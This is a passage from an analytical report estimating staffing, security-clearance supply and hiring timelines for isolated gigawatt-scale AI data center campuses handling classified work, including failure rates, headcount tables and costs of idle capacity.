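For power and cooling, the middle case assumes four technicians on duty in each of the eight buildings, which makes 32 posts, or 160 people at five per post. The low case assumes two technicians per building and the high case six.

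### How often machines fail

The best-known failure rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100 processors. Scaled to 500,000 processors:

419 ÷ 54 × 500,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 240 interruptions a day

Newer data from Meta support both a lower and a higher estimate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 processors. With eight processors per server, the model campus would have 62,500 servers and about 140 interruptions a day. The paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 processors, or 400 a day when scaled to the campus. The larger cluster spans several buildings and needs more network equipment to connect them, which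 may explain part of the difference.

Most interruptions start with hardware. The share was 78 percent in the Llama 3 run, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the same in the 32,000-processor job. But a hardware fault doesn't always need a technician. A memory error can stop a program but leave the processor usable, and a network link may recover by itself.

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two studies of how often restarting a job on the same machines resolved a failure. Restarting resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73 percent in a study of 256 processors. The remaining failures, about 77 and 27 percent respectively, needed something more, though sometimes only a reset that software can perform.

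These ranges give three cases for the number of repairs:

- Low: 27 percent of 140 interruptions, or about 40 repairs a day.
- Middle: half of 240, or 120 a day.
- High: 77 percent of 400, or about 310 a day.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, the campus would have 42 to 104 failures a day. This rough estimate falls between the low and middle cases.

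Interruptions are an imperfect measure of repairs. A broken fan or backup power supply needs replacing even if training continues, and one bad machine can interrupt training many times. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

A much larger figure from ByteDance is unsuitable for planning repairs because it probably includes many software errors, or failures from a bigger group of machines. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 processors, or about 425 a day. That is more than 50 times the daily rate of interruptions in the larger Llama 3 cluster.

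Repair times are the weakest part of the calculation. These studies measure how long training stops, which Salpekar and colleagues cut from ten minutes to three, but a technician may need hours to fix the machine. The three cases assume 2, 3 and 4 hours to fetch the part, replace it, test the server and complete the records. Diagnosis should add little time in most cases, because Meta's software identified the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures.

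The middle case therefore needs 120 × 3 ÷ 4.8 = 75 hardware technicians, and the high case about 260. The formula gives only 17 for the low case, but that case uses 40, the number needed to keep one technician in each building at all times.

A campus can reduce its night shifts by keeping spare servers running. Training moves to a spare when a machine fails, and technicians repair the broken machines in batches during the day. This makes the jobs easier to fill, though it doesn't reduce the total hours of work.

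### What isolation adds

Software staff, who mostly work remotely for an ordinary campus, are the largest addition. The low case uses Oracle's figure of about 50 initial staff for an isolated region. The middle case assumes 25 posts staffed around the clock, which requires 125 people, because an AI cluster also needs specialists in training software and fast networks. Automated restarts can run inside the isolated network, but the hardest faults still need skilled people. Meta's investigations of numerical errors, for example, took several hours to several days each.

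Operators who work from a secure room in another city would still count toward the total, but they would not need to be recruited near the campus.

Secure areas also need their own guards to check people and devices at each entrance and answer alarms within minutes. The middle case assumes two guard posts per building. It also requires a second technician for half of all repairs, and the high case requires one for every repair.

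The number of escorts is harder to estimate because it depends on whether visitors work alone or in groups. If many failures need the manufacturer's engineers, as at IBM, the site must either have more escorts or train its own technicians to do those repairs.

Other staff track and destroy storage media, move software updates into the network, and manage spare parts. An isolated facility needs a large parts store because every delivery has to pass through security. At 120 repairs a day and one part per repair, a 30-day supply is 3,600 parts. The middle case assumes four posts staffed around the clock for all this work, plus ten people on day shifts.

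### The total per gigawatt

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling technicians | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Hardware technicians | 40 | 75 | 260 |
| Guards outside the secure areas | 40 | 80 | 150 |
| Logistics, cabling, safety and management | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| **Ordinary campus** | **200** | **415** | **850** |
| Software and network operators | 50 | 125 | 300 |
| Guards for secure areas | 40 | 80 | 120 |
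| Second technicians for sensitive repairs | 0 | 40 | 260 |
| Escorts | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Media control, transfers and spare parts | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Security office | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| **Added by isolation** | **120** | **325** | **860** |
| **Total** | **320** | **740** | **1,710** |

The numbers for guards, logistics, escorts and the security office are judgments that aren't based on published workload data. The totals for an ordinary campus fall within the range of the more credible reported figures, which gives the estimates some support. Using Oracle's figure of 1,000 people per gigawatt for the ordinary staff would raise the high total to about 1,900.

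Isolation increases the middle estimate by nearly 80 percent. Requiring a second technician adds 260 people to the high case, more than any other assumption. A site could cut many of these posts by removing storage drives before repairs and requiring two people only for machines that still hold sensitive data.

Excluding guards who stay outside the secure areas, about 280 posts need a clearance in the low case, 660 in the middle case and 1,560 in the high case. A few office and delivery jobs might also be exempt if the site keeps them outside the secure boundary.

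The campus would also have to keep recruiting. Paul Jones, citing the staffing company Kelly, writes that other employers hire away a quarter of data center technicians every year. If that rate applied to all 740 posts, the site would need about 185 replacements a year. The rate might be lower for cleared staff, or higher if competitors bid for them.

### Construction crews

Construction takes far more people than operation. Oracle reported more than 6,400 workers a day at Abilene in September 2025. Pitcock later gave a figure of more than 8,000, but that includes everyone who had supported the project up to March 2026, so it doesn't show that the daily crew had grown. For other Oracle campuses, Pitcock gives 2,500 to 3,000 construction jobs in Michigan, about 4,000 each in New Mexico and Wisconsin, and 5,000 in Shackelford County.

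According to JLARC, a single building takes 12 to 18 months to construct and needs about 1,500 workers at the peak. Constructing eight buildings at once would need 12,000, but developers usually stagger the work. A planner could reasonably assume a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 workers for a gigawatt campus, with 6,000 as a middle figure.

More people will pass through the gate than work on the site at any one time. Quartz cites research on western boomtowns where construction turnover reached 100 to 200 percent a year. At those rates, a site that kept a workforce of 6,000 for 18 months would have to check the identities of 15,000 to 24,000 people.

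If classified data arrived before the crews finished, escorting 6,000 workers in groups of five would take 1,200 escorts at a time, more than the entire permanent staff in the middle case.

### Replacing the hardware

The computers wear out or become obsolete long before the building does. The Virginia Department of Taxation says the industry's rule of thumb is to replace them every five years, though more companies are moving to longer cycles. AI operators have a strong reason to replace hardware early. Epoch AI's figures imply that Microsoft's new site at Abilene will get almost 80 percent more computing from each megawatt than its neighbor.

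Suppose each rack holds 72 processors, as in Nvidia's GB200 system, and takes 40 hours of labor to replace, connect and test. The campus has about 6,900 racks, so replacing them all takes roughly 280,000 hours. That would occupy about 270 people for six months.

Replacing a fifth of the racks every year would require only about 32 permanent technicians. This suits an isolated facility because its own cleared staff could do the work and would know the site. But the campus would run several generations of hardware at once, which can slow a training job that uses all of them.

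New racks may also need more power and cooling than the building can supply, which brings electricians and pipefitters back in large numbers. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes retrofits and later building phases as a source of regular waves of short-term jobs. As with staged construction, the site can limit the need for escorts by walling off one hall at a time after removing its storage media.

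### Amazon's 1.3-gigawatt plan

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. It will divide the capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, but hasn't published the split.

The split matters because GovCloud staff don't need clearances. Heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* explains that GovCloud is for sensitive but unclassified work. However, AWS's dedicated government facilities meet standards on employees' nationality, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025).

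The next table applies the per-gigawatt estimates to three possible splits. It uses the same estimates for Secret and Top Secret capacity, and assumes that GovCloud needs the middle staffing figure for an ordinary campus.

| Classified share of 1.3 gigawatts | Classified staff: low | Middle | High | GovCloud staff, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 100 | 240 | 560 | 400 |
| One half | 210 | 480 | 1,110 | 270 |
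| All | 420 | 960 | 2,220 | 0 |

If Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts refer only to the computers, the sites would draw about 1.7 gigawatts in total, and every staffing figure would be about 30 percent higher. Dividing the capacity among several campuses would also raise the figures, because each campus needs its own guards, parts store and security office.

Amazon planned to break ground on its $50 billion expansion in 2026. MeriTalk reported that the company gave no locations or detailed construction schedule when it announced the plan. Amazon mentioned the expansion again in a mid-2026 summary of its Washington conference but did not report any construction progress.

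On August 26, 2026, AWS and Nvidia made a more specific commitment to install 100,000 Nvidia processors for federal and national security work at Impact Level 6 and above, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). That level covers information classified as Secret, so the whole installation would need an isolated facility with cleared staff. At the model campus's density, it would draw about 0.2 gigawatts and need roughly 150 people in the middle case, or more if Amazon spreads it over several sites. Amazon didn't say whether these processors are part of the 1.3 gigawatts.

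## Whether there are enough cleared people for gigawatt clusters

Ten one-gigawatt campuses would need about 6,600 cleared people in the middle case. That is roughly half a percent of the people who had a Top Secret clearance in 2019, so the country has enough cleared people in total, but probably not enough who already know how to run a data center. An operator can avoid most of that shortage by sponsoring local technicians for clearances about 18 months before opening. An operator that hires only people who are already cleared, or opens at the same time as several competitors, may not find enough staff.

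### How many people have a Top Secret clearance

The latest detailed official count of clearance holders is in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) also gives 2019 as the last year for which ODNI had released such a count.

| Top Secret, October 1, 2019 | Eligible | In access | Eligible but not in access | Approved during the year |
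|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including military | 711,404 | 605,579 | 105,825 | 182,062 |
| Contractors | 497,271 | 472,576 | 24,695 | 157,964 |
| Other | 175,385 | 173,803 | 1,582 | 7,820 |
| **Total** | **1,384,060** | **1,251,958** | **132,102** | **347,846** |

Contractors made up 36 percent of the total. Their true share was probably a little higher, because the "other" row mixes government and contractor staff from a database that doesn't record who employs them.

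The total had changed little in the preceding years. It was 1.36 million at the start of fiscal 2016, according to the Federation of American Scientists' post *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* shows that it fell to 1.31 million by October 2017.

Of the 132,000 people who were eligible but not in access, 80 percent worked for the government, so most of them probably aren't a reserve for vendors. ODNI explains that agencies clear some people, such as those who support the military, in case they suddenly need access. ClearanceJobs describes others as retired, unemployed or working in jobs that don't need a clearance. The 24,695 contractors in the group are the closest thing to a reserve, and ten campuses would need the equivalent of a quarter of them.

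The yearly approvals overstate how many new people the government clears, because they include renewals. They also jumped from 213,687 the year before, as the government worked through its backlog. The number of high-risk initial cases DCSA receives is a better guide. It received about 142,000 in the year to March 2026, although some were for jobs with no classified access.

More recent counts conflict. Jones's *Security Clearance Guide 2026* cites ODNI for a figure of 3.7 million cleared people at all levels at the end of fiscal 2023, including 1.26 million with Top Secret. But ClearanceJobs reported that the Defense Department alone had more than 5 million eligible people that year, only 2.2 million of whom had access to classified information. The Performance Accountability Council notes that the department's count includes people who have left but keep their eligibility, which probably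 explains much of the gap.

All of these counts could be badly wrong. When GAO checked 28 official statistics on the size of agencies' cleared populations, it found 10 incomplete and 14 inaccurate, including nine that were off by at least 50 percent. But even if the true number of Top Secret holders were half the official one, ten campuses would need only about 1 percent of them.

### Demand as a share of the supply

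The headcount estimates for a single campus gave 280 to 1,560 cleared posts. The table multiplies them by ten.

| Ten gigawatts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared posts | 2,800 | 6,600 | 15,600 |
| Share of all Top Secret holders in 2019 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Share of contractors with Top Secret in 2019 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of a year's high-risk cases, if all are new | 2% | 5% | 11% |

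A simpler calculation from published job figures gives a similar result. At 250 to 1,000 people per gigawatt, ten gigawatts would need 2,500 to 10,000 people, which is under 1 percent of the people who held Top Secret clearances at the start of fiscal 2016.

The queue for investigations could also absorb them. If the operators submitted 10,000 new cases on one day, they would add 7 to 8 percent to DCSA's June inventory, which official reports put at either 121,000 or more than 152,000 cases. That percentage slightly understates the added work, because most cases in the queue are simpler than a Top Secret investigation. DCSA receives about 390 high-risk cases a day, so 10,000 is 26 days' worth. Without more investigators, people waiting for high-risk investigations would wait almost a month longer. Spreading the requests over a year would delay this increase but not prevent it, unless DCSA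 finished more cases per day.

Replacing people who leave would add little. If a quarter of the 6,600 left each year, the ten campuses would need 1,650 replacements a year, or about 1 percent of annual high-risk cases.

These figures are a good reason to think clearances need not limit the building of AI campuses. Most software developers can work outside the facility without clearances, and operators can sponsor clearances for citizens who already have the right skills. However, the comparison treats all cleared people as interchangeable, even though some, such as intelligence analysts, lack the skills for jobs like repairing chillers.

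### Whether cleared people have the right trades

Nobody seems to publish a count of cleared people by trade, but a rough estimate is possible. Alpha Apex Group's *The Complete Guide to Data Center Technician Staffing* cites Census Bureau figures of just over 500,000 US data center jobs in 2023. That is about 0.3 percent of the roughly 160 million US workers. If people with Top Secret access were as likely to work in data centers as US workers overall, about 3,900 would, which is too few to staff ten campuses.

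The real number could be several times higher, because intelligence and defense agencies employ many computer specialists. Even if it were three times as high, the ten campuses would need more than half of all cleared data center workers in the country. Most of these workers already have jobs, many in the classified cloud regions of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

An operator can therefore either train cleared people in data center work or get clearances for data center workers. Training works for some posts, and Amazon already offers it. The staffing company Kelly Services advises recruiting from telecommunications and power grid operations (Kalser, 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*). The armed forces have people with similar skills. But Indeed Hiring Lab finds that data center jobs rarely attract people from unrelated fields. Many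 applicants most recently worked as network engineers or data center technicians.

Clearing data center workers draws on a far larger pool, since 6,600 is only 1.3 percent of 500,000, but these workers are also scarce. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of the jobs had been advertised for more than a month. In a 2023 Uptime Institute survey, 58 percent of companies had trouble filling vacancies. Data center job postings more than doubled in the two years to June 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

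The shortage doesn't look severe, though. Six weeks to fill a vacancy is short compared with the year that a new clearance can take. Employers still don't advertise signing bonuses more often for data center jobs than for others, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. But hourly installation and maintenance workers earn 42 percent more at data centers than elsewhere, which is about $10 an hour more.

The shortage of electricians is more severe, but it mostly affects construction. Google's data center lead spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of open skilled trade jobs (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*). Classet cites an industry estimate that US construction needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 more in 2027, and lists electricians as the scarcest trade for data centers. Ten campuses would need about 1,600 permanent power and cooling technicians,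 only some of them electricians. The operator would compete for them with its own builders, who may offer more overtime.

Retirement will add to the need for replacements. Cawley (2026) reports that almost a quarter of data center staff could retire within ten years, or about 2.5 percent a year. That is a tenth of the rate at which other employers hire them away.

### Whether they live near the sites

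Cresa's *Why Cleared Talent Gives Northern Virginia a Competitive Advantage in Defense Tech* describes Northern Virginia as having one of the country's largest concentrations of cleared professionals. Cresa is a property firm with an interest in promoting office markets, but the claim is plausible because the CIA, the Pentagon and many contractors are there. The region also has many data center workers. Indeed Hiring Lab found that data center roles made up 8 percent of job postings in the Washington area, and that 68 percent of applicants for them lived locally.

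Developers tend to build gigawatt campuses where land and power are available, such as Abilene in Texas or rural Louisiana. In Washington Court House, a small data center hub in Ohio, only 7 percent of applicants were local. This suggests that a remote site can't fill its jobs locally, but that technicians from elsewhere will apply. Many technicians are used to moving around, and about a quarter of data center job postings list up to 50 percent travel.

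Cleared technicians have less reason to move, because someone in Northern Virginia can change employers without relocating. The operator of a remote site would therefore do better to sponsor clearances for people who already live nearby or were willing to move there anyway. It could also recruit from a military base, such as Dyess Air Force Base in Abilene, where some of the people who leave the service each year will have technical training and a clearance.

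The operator can also move some of the work off site. In the middle case, software and network operators fill about 125 of the 660 cleared posts, and most of them could work from a secure room near Washington. The other 535 or so people have to live near the campus.

Troan (2026), in *In Focus*, writes that for defense-related projects, access to already cleared workers can narrow the choice of location before anyone discusses tax incentives or real estate. Planners of a gigawatt campus have less choice, because few places can supply that much electricity, and they will usually have to accept the local labor market wherever the power is available.

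### Competition from other employers

Korn Ferry's *In Search of Cleared Workers* describes bidding wars among defense companies, which rush to find cleared staff whenever a contract comes up for bid. The 25,000 people Amazon planned to hire for its new offices near Washington equaled about a sixth of the area's private-sector defense and government IT workforce, which was therefore around 150,000 people. The ten campuses' 6,600 posts would equal about 4 percent of that workforce. The local market could absorb that many hires over several years, but trying to fill all the posts at once would push up pay.

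An operator can solve its own hiring problem by paying more. Jones cites a premium of $30,000 to $45,000 a year for mid-career staff with TS/SCI, so paying it to all 660 people at a campus would cost $20 million to $30 million a year. But in the short run, higher pay only moves cleared people from one employer to another, so it can't work for every operator at once. Agencies could also lose staff to the sites that store their classified data. ClearanceJobs observed that the cleared population had not changed massively in 20 years, and that this lack of flexibility makes hiring harder.

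Some cleared people are leaving government anyway. *America's security depends on people, not just technology* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a Washington Post report from August of a historic number of retirements and resignations at the CIA. Some of these people could run a security office or a network, though few are likely to have maintained generators. According to GAO, the new vetting rules require a new initial determination for people who have been away from government for more than five years, so those who left more recently may have fewer steps to repeat and may be able to return to cleared work quickly.

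### Polygraph examiners and inspectors

The government can't quickly add polygraph examiners. ODNI's 2017 report described rising demand for them across the intelligence agencies. The federal training center had enlarged its classes but was not running more of them each year, and several agencies said competition for examiners and investigators was raising costs and delaying clearances. ODNI repeated the complaint about competition two years later. More recent figures are hard to find, so the shortage may have eased.

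If an examiner completes four tests a week for 50 weeks, one campus with 660 new people needs roughly three examiners for a year, and ten campuses need roughly 33. Repeat tests would raise both numbers. An agency could probably lend three examiners to an important project, but if it sponsored all ten campuses, it might have to delay testing its own recruits to free 33 examiners.

DCSA also has too few inspectors to check whether companies protect classified information properly. *DOD Has Known About the DCSA Workforce Gap for Years*, an online summary of a GAO audit, reports that the agency completed only about a third of its required reviews in fiscal 2023. That June, its director told the Pentagon that it had the resources for 25 to 30 percent of its required oversight. The director recommended adding 436 staff, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 specialists in classified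 computer systems. The Pentagon had not acted on any of the director's three proposals by September 2025. It has promised a plan by the end of 2026.

Ten campuses would add little to the thousands of facilities that DCSA already oversees, but their subcontractors would add more. If each campus used 30 small firms that needed their own facility clearances, DCSA would have 300 more companies to vet and review. A missed review doesn't stop a site from hiring or operating, so missed reviews are more likely to weaken security than to delay opening. DCSA finds 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. An operator can partly make up for late reviews by paying for independent inspections.

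### When the answer changes

One or two campuses with 18 months' notice could almost certainly find enough people. Several changes to the plan would make that much harder.

| Change to the plan | What it would require | Are there enough people? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the construction crews of ten campuses | 150,000 to 240,000 more people in 18 months | No |
| Hiring only people who are already cleared, for ten campuses | More than half of an estimated 3,900 to 12,000 cleared data center workers, or more than exist | Probably not |
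| Opening ten campuses in the same few months | The same technicians, polygraph slots and approvals at once | Doubtful |
| Clearing all researchers | Citizenship, which many researchers don't have | Not for non-citizens |
| Building 100 gigawatts | 66,000 cleared people, or 13 percent of contractors with Top Secret in 2019 | Only over many years |

Clearing construction crews has by far the largest effect. With the turnover seen in western boomtowns, 15,000 to 24,000 people would work on each campus over 18 months. DCSA normally receives about 213,000 high-risk cases in that time, so ten campuses could roughly double that number. Many workers would also leave before they could use their clearances, because a new Top Secret clearance takes about eight months and the average worker stays for 6 to 12 months at a turnover of 100 to 200 percent a year.

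When the campuses open matters almost as much as how many cleared people there are. A campus that opens alone can outbid other employers for the few hundred experienced people it needs. If ten open in the same year, they compete for the same shift leaders, network engineers and security officers. The government could reduce this problem by staggering its contracts, but that would delay computing capacity it may want quickly.

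The SL5 task force's target is to activate the highest level of security within six months of a decision. If that level required government clearances, nobody who lacked one on the day of the decision would be ready in time. A company that wants to be able to meet that target has to find a sponsor and get its core staff cleared in advance, or rely on private vetting.

### What an idle campus costs

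Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. Written off evenly over five years, that gives:

$44 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $24 million a day

Only about 770 megawatts of the model campus's gigawatt goes to computing, so the daily loss is closer to $18.5 million. Buildings and power equipment also last much longer than five years. If they last 20, the loss falls to about $14 million a day.

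An industry estimate relayed by Classet is lower still, at $14.2 million for a one-month delay to a 60-megawatt data center, which scales to about $8 million a day for a gigawatt. The estimate covers data centers in general, most of which hold much less expensive hardware.

Wages are small compared with the cost of an idle cluster. Paying all 660 cleared staff $150,000 each for a full year before opening would cost $99 million, the same as four to seven days of idleness at $14 million to $24 million a day. An operator that hires late to save money therefore risks losing far more than it saves if it has no other way to open on time.

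But a staff shortage will rarely leave a whole campus idle. If the operator can staff seven of the eight buildings, it loses roughly $2 million to $3 million a day, about an eighth of the figure for the whole campus. If it has enough operating staff but too few repair technicians, broken servers accumulate and the campus gradually loses capacity. The operator can also postpone delivery of the processors if it sees the shortage coming, although it might lose its place in the manufacturer's queue.

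Another option is to open the campus with uncleared staff and unclassified work, then convert it to classified work later. This would keep the hardware busy, but the accrediting official would have to accept machines that uncleared people had handled for months. The operator should ask the official about this before relying on the option.

### A hiring schedule counted back from opening day

The schedule below is for one campus with 660 cleared posts. It assumes the operator fills 220 posts with people who already have a clearance and sponsors 440 people who don't. It allows a year for each new clearance, including SCI approval and the polygraph.

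Some candidates won't make it. In 2017, the ten intelligence agencies in ODNI's report refused between 0 and 5.9 percent of applicants. The lowest rates are misleading, because some agencies reject people at an earlier stage and don't count them. The schedule assumes that the government refuses 5 percent and that one in five of the others drops out while waiting. That leaves 76 percent:

440 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 334

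The rule against stockpiling clearances makes it difficult to cover the losses by sponsoring 580 people from the start, but the operator can replace each candidate as soon as they drop out. If it starts 18 months before opening and the losses occur six months later on average, the 106 replacements still have a year, and about 80 of them will be ready. That brings the total to 414, which is 26 short.

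Some staff will also leave before the campus opens. If a quarter of staff leave each year, the operator loses about 42 of the 334 in the six months after they are cleared. It also loses about 14 of the 220 experienced recruits if they start three months before opening. Altogether it is about 80 people short, so it should recruit 300 already-cleared people instead of 220.

| Months before opening | What the operator does |
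|---|---|
| 30 to 24 | Wins the classified contract, gets its facility clearance and identifies the maintenance firms that need their own |
| 24 to 18 | Hires the facility security officer and shift leaders, and agrees with the customer on polygraph requirements and a block of test dates |
| 18 | Makes 440 job offers and submits the clearance requests |
| 18 to 12 | Replaces each candidate who drops out or is refused |
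| 12 | Submits the last requests that are likely to finish by opening day |
| 12 to 6 | Trains waiting staff at an unclassified data center on the same equipment |
| 6 | Brings in the first newly cleared staff to test the power, cooling and network |
| 6 to 3 | Recruits the 300 people who already have clearances, starting with the hardest posts |
| 3 to 1 | Gets agency approvals for each person and runs full shifts, including nights and weekends |
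| 0 | Opens the halls that it can staff, and adds others as more clearances arrive |

The customer has to agree that the first staff need access six months before opening. Otherwise the operator can't justify requesting their clearances so early.

The schedule fits most construction projects but leaves no spare time in the fastest ones. Epoch AI found that sites took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The operator of a campus that takes three years can win the contract as late as six months after construction starts, but if the campus takes only one year, the operator has to make the job offers six months before construction starts.

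The dropout rate is the easiest of these assumptions to improve. An operator can put all 440 candidates on the payroll as soon as they accept, so that they don't have to keep an old job while they wait for clearance. That would cost up to $66 million over a year, about as much as leaving the cluster idle for three to five days, so it would pay for itself if the cluster opened a week earlier.

Three months before opening, managers should count the people who have the agency approvals and completed polygraph needed to work a shift, and compare that number with the number of posts in each hall. If the site is 60 people short, managers still have time to borrow cleared staff from another site, delay one hall or negotiate a later delivery of processors.
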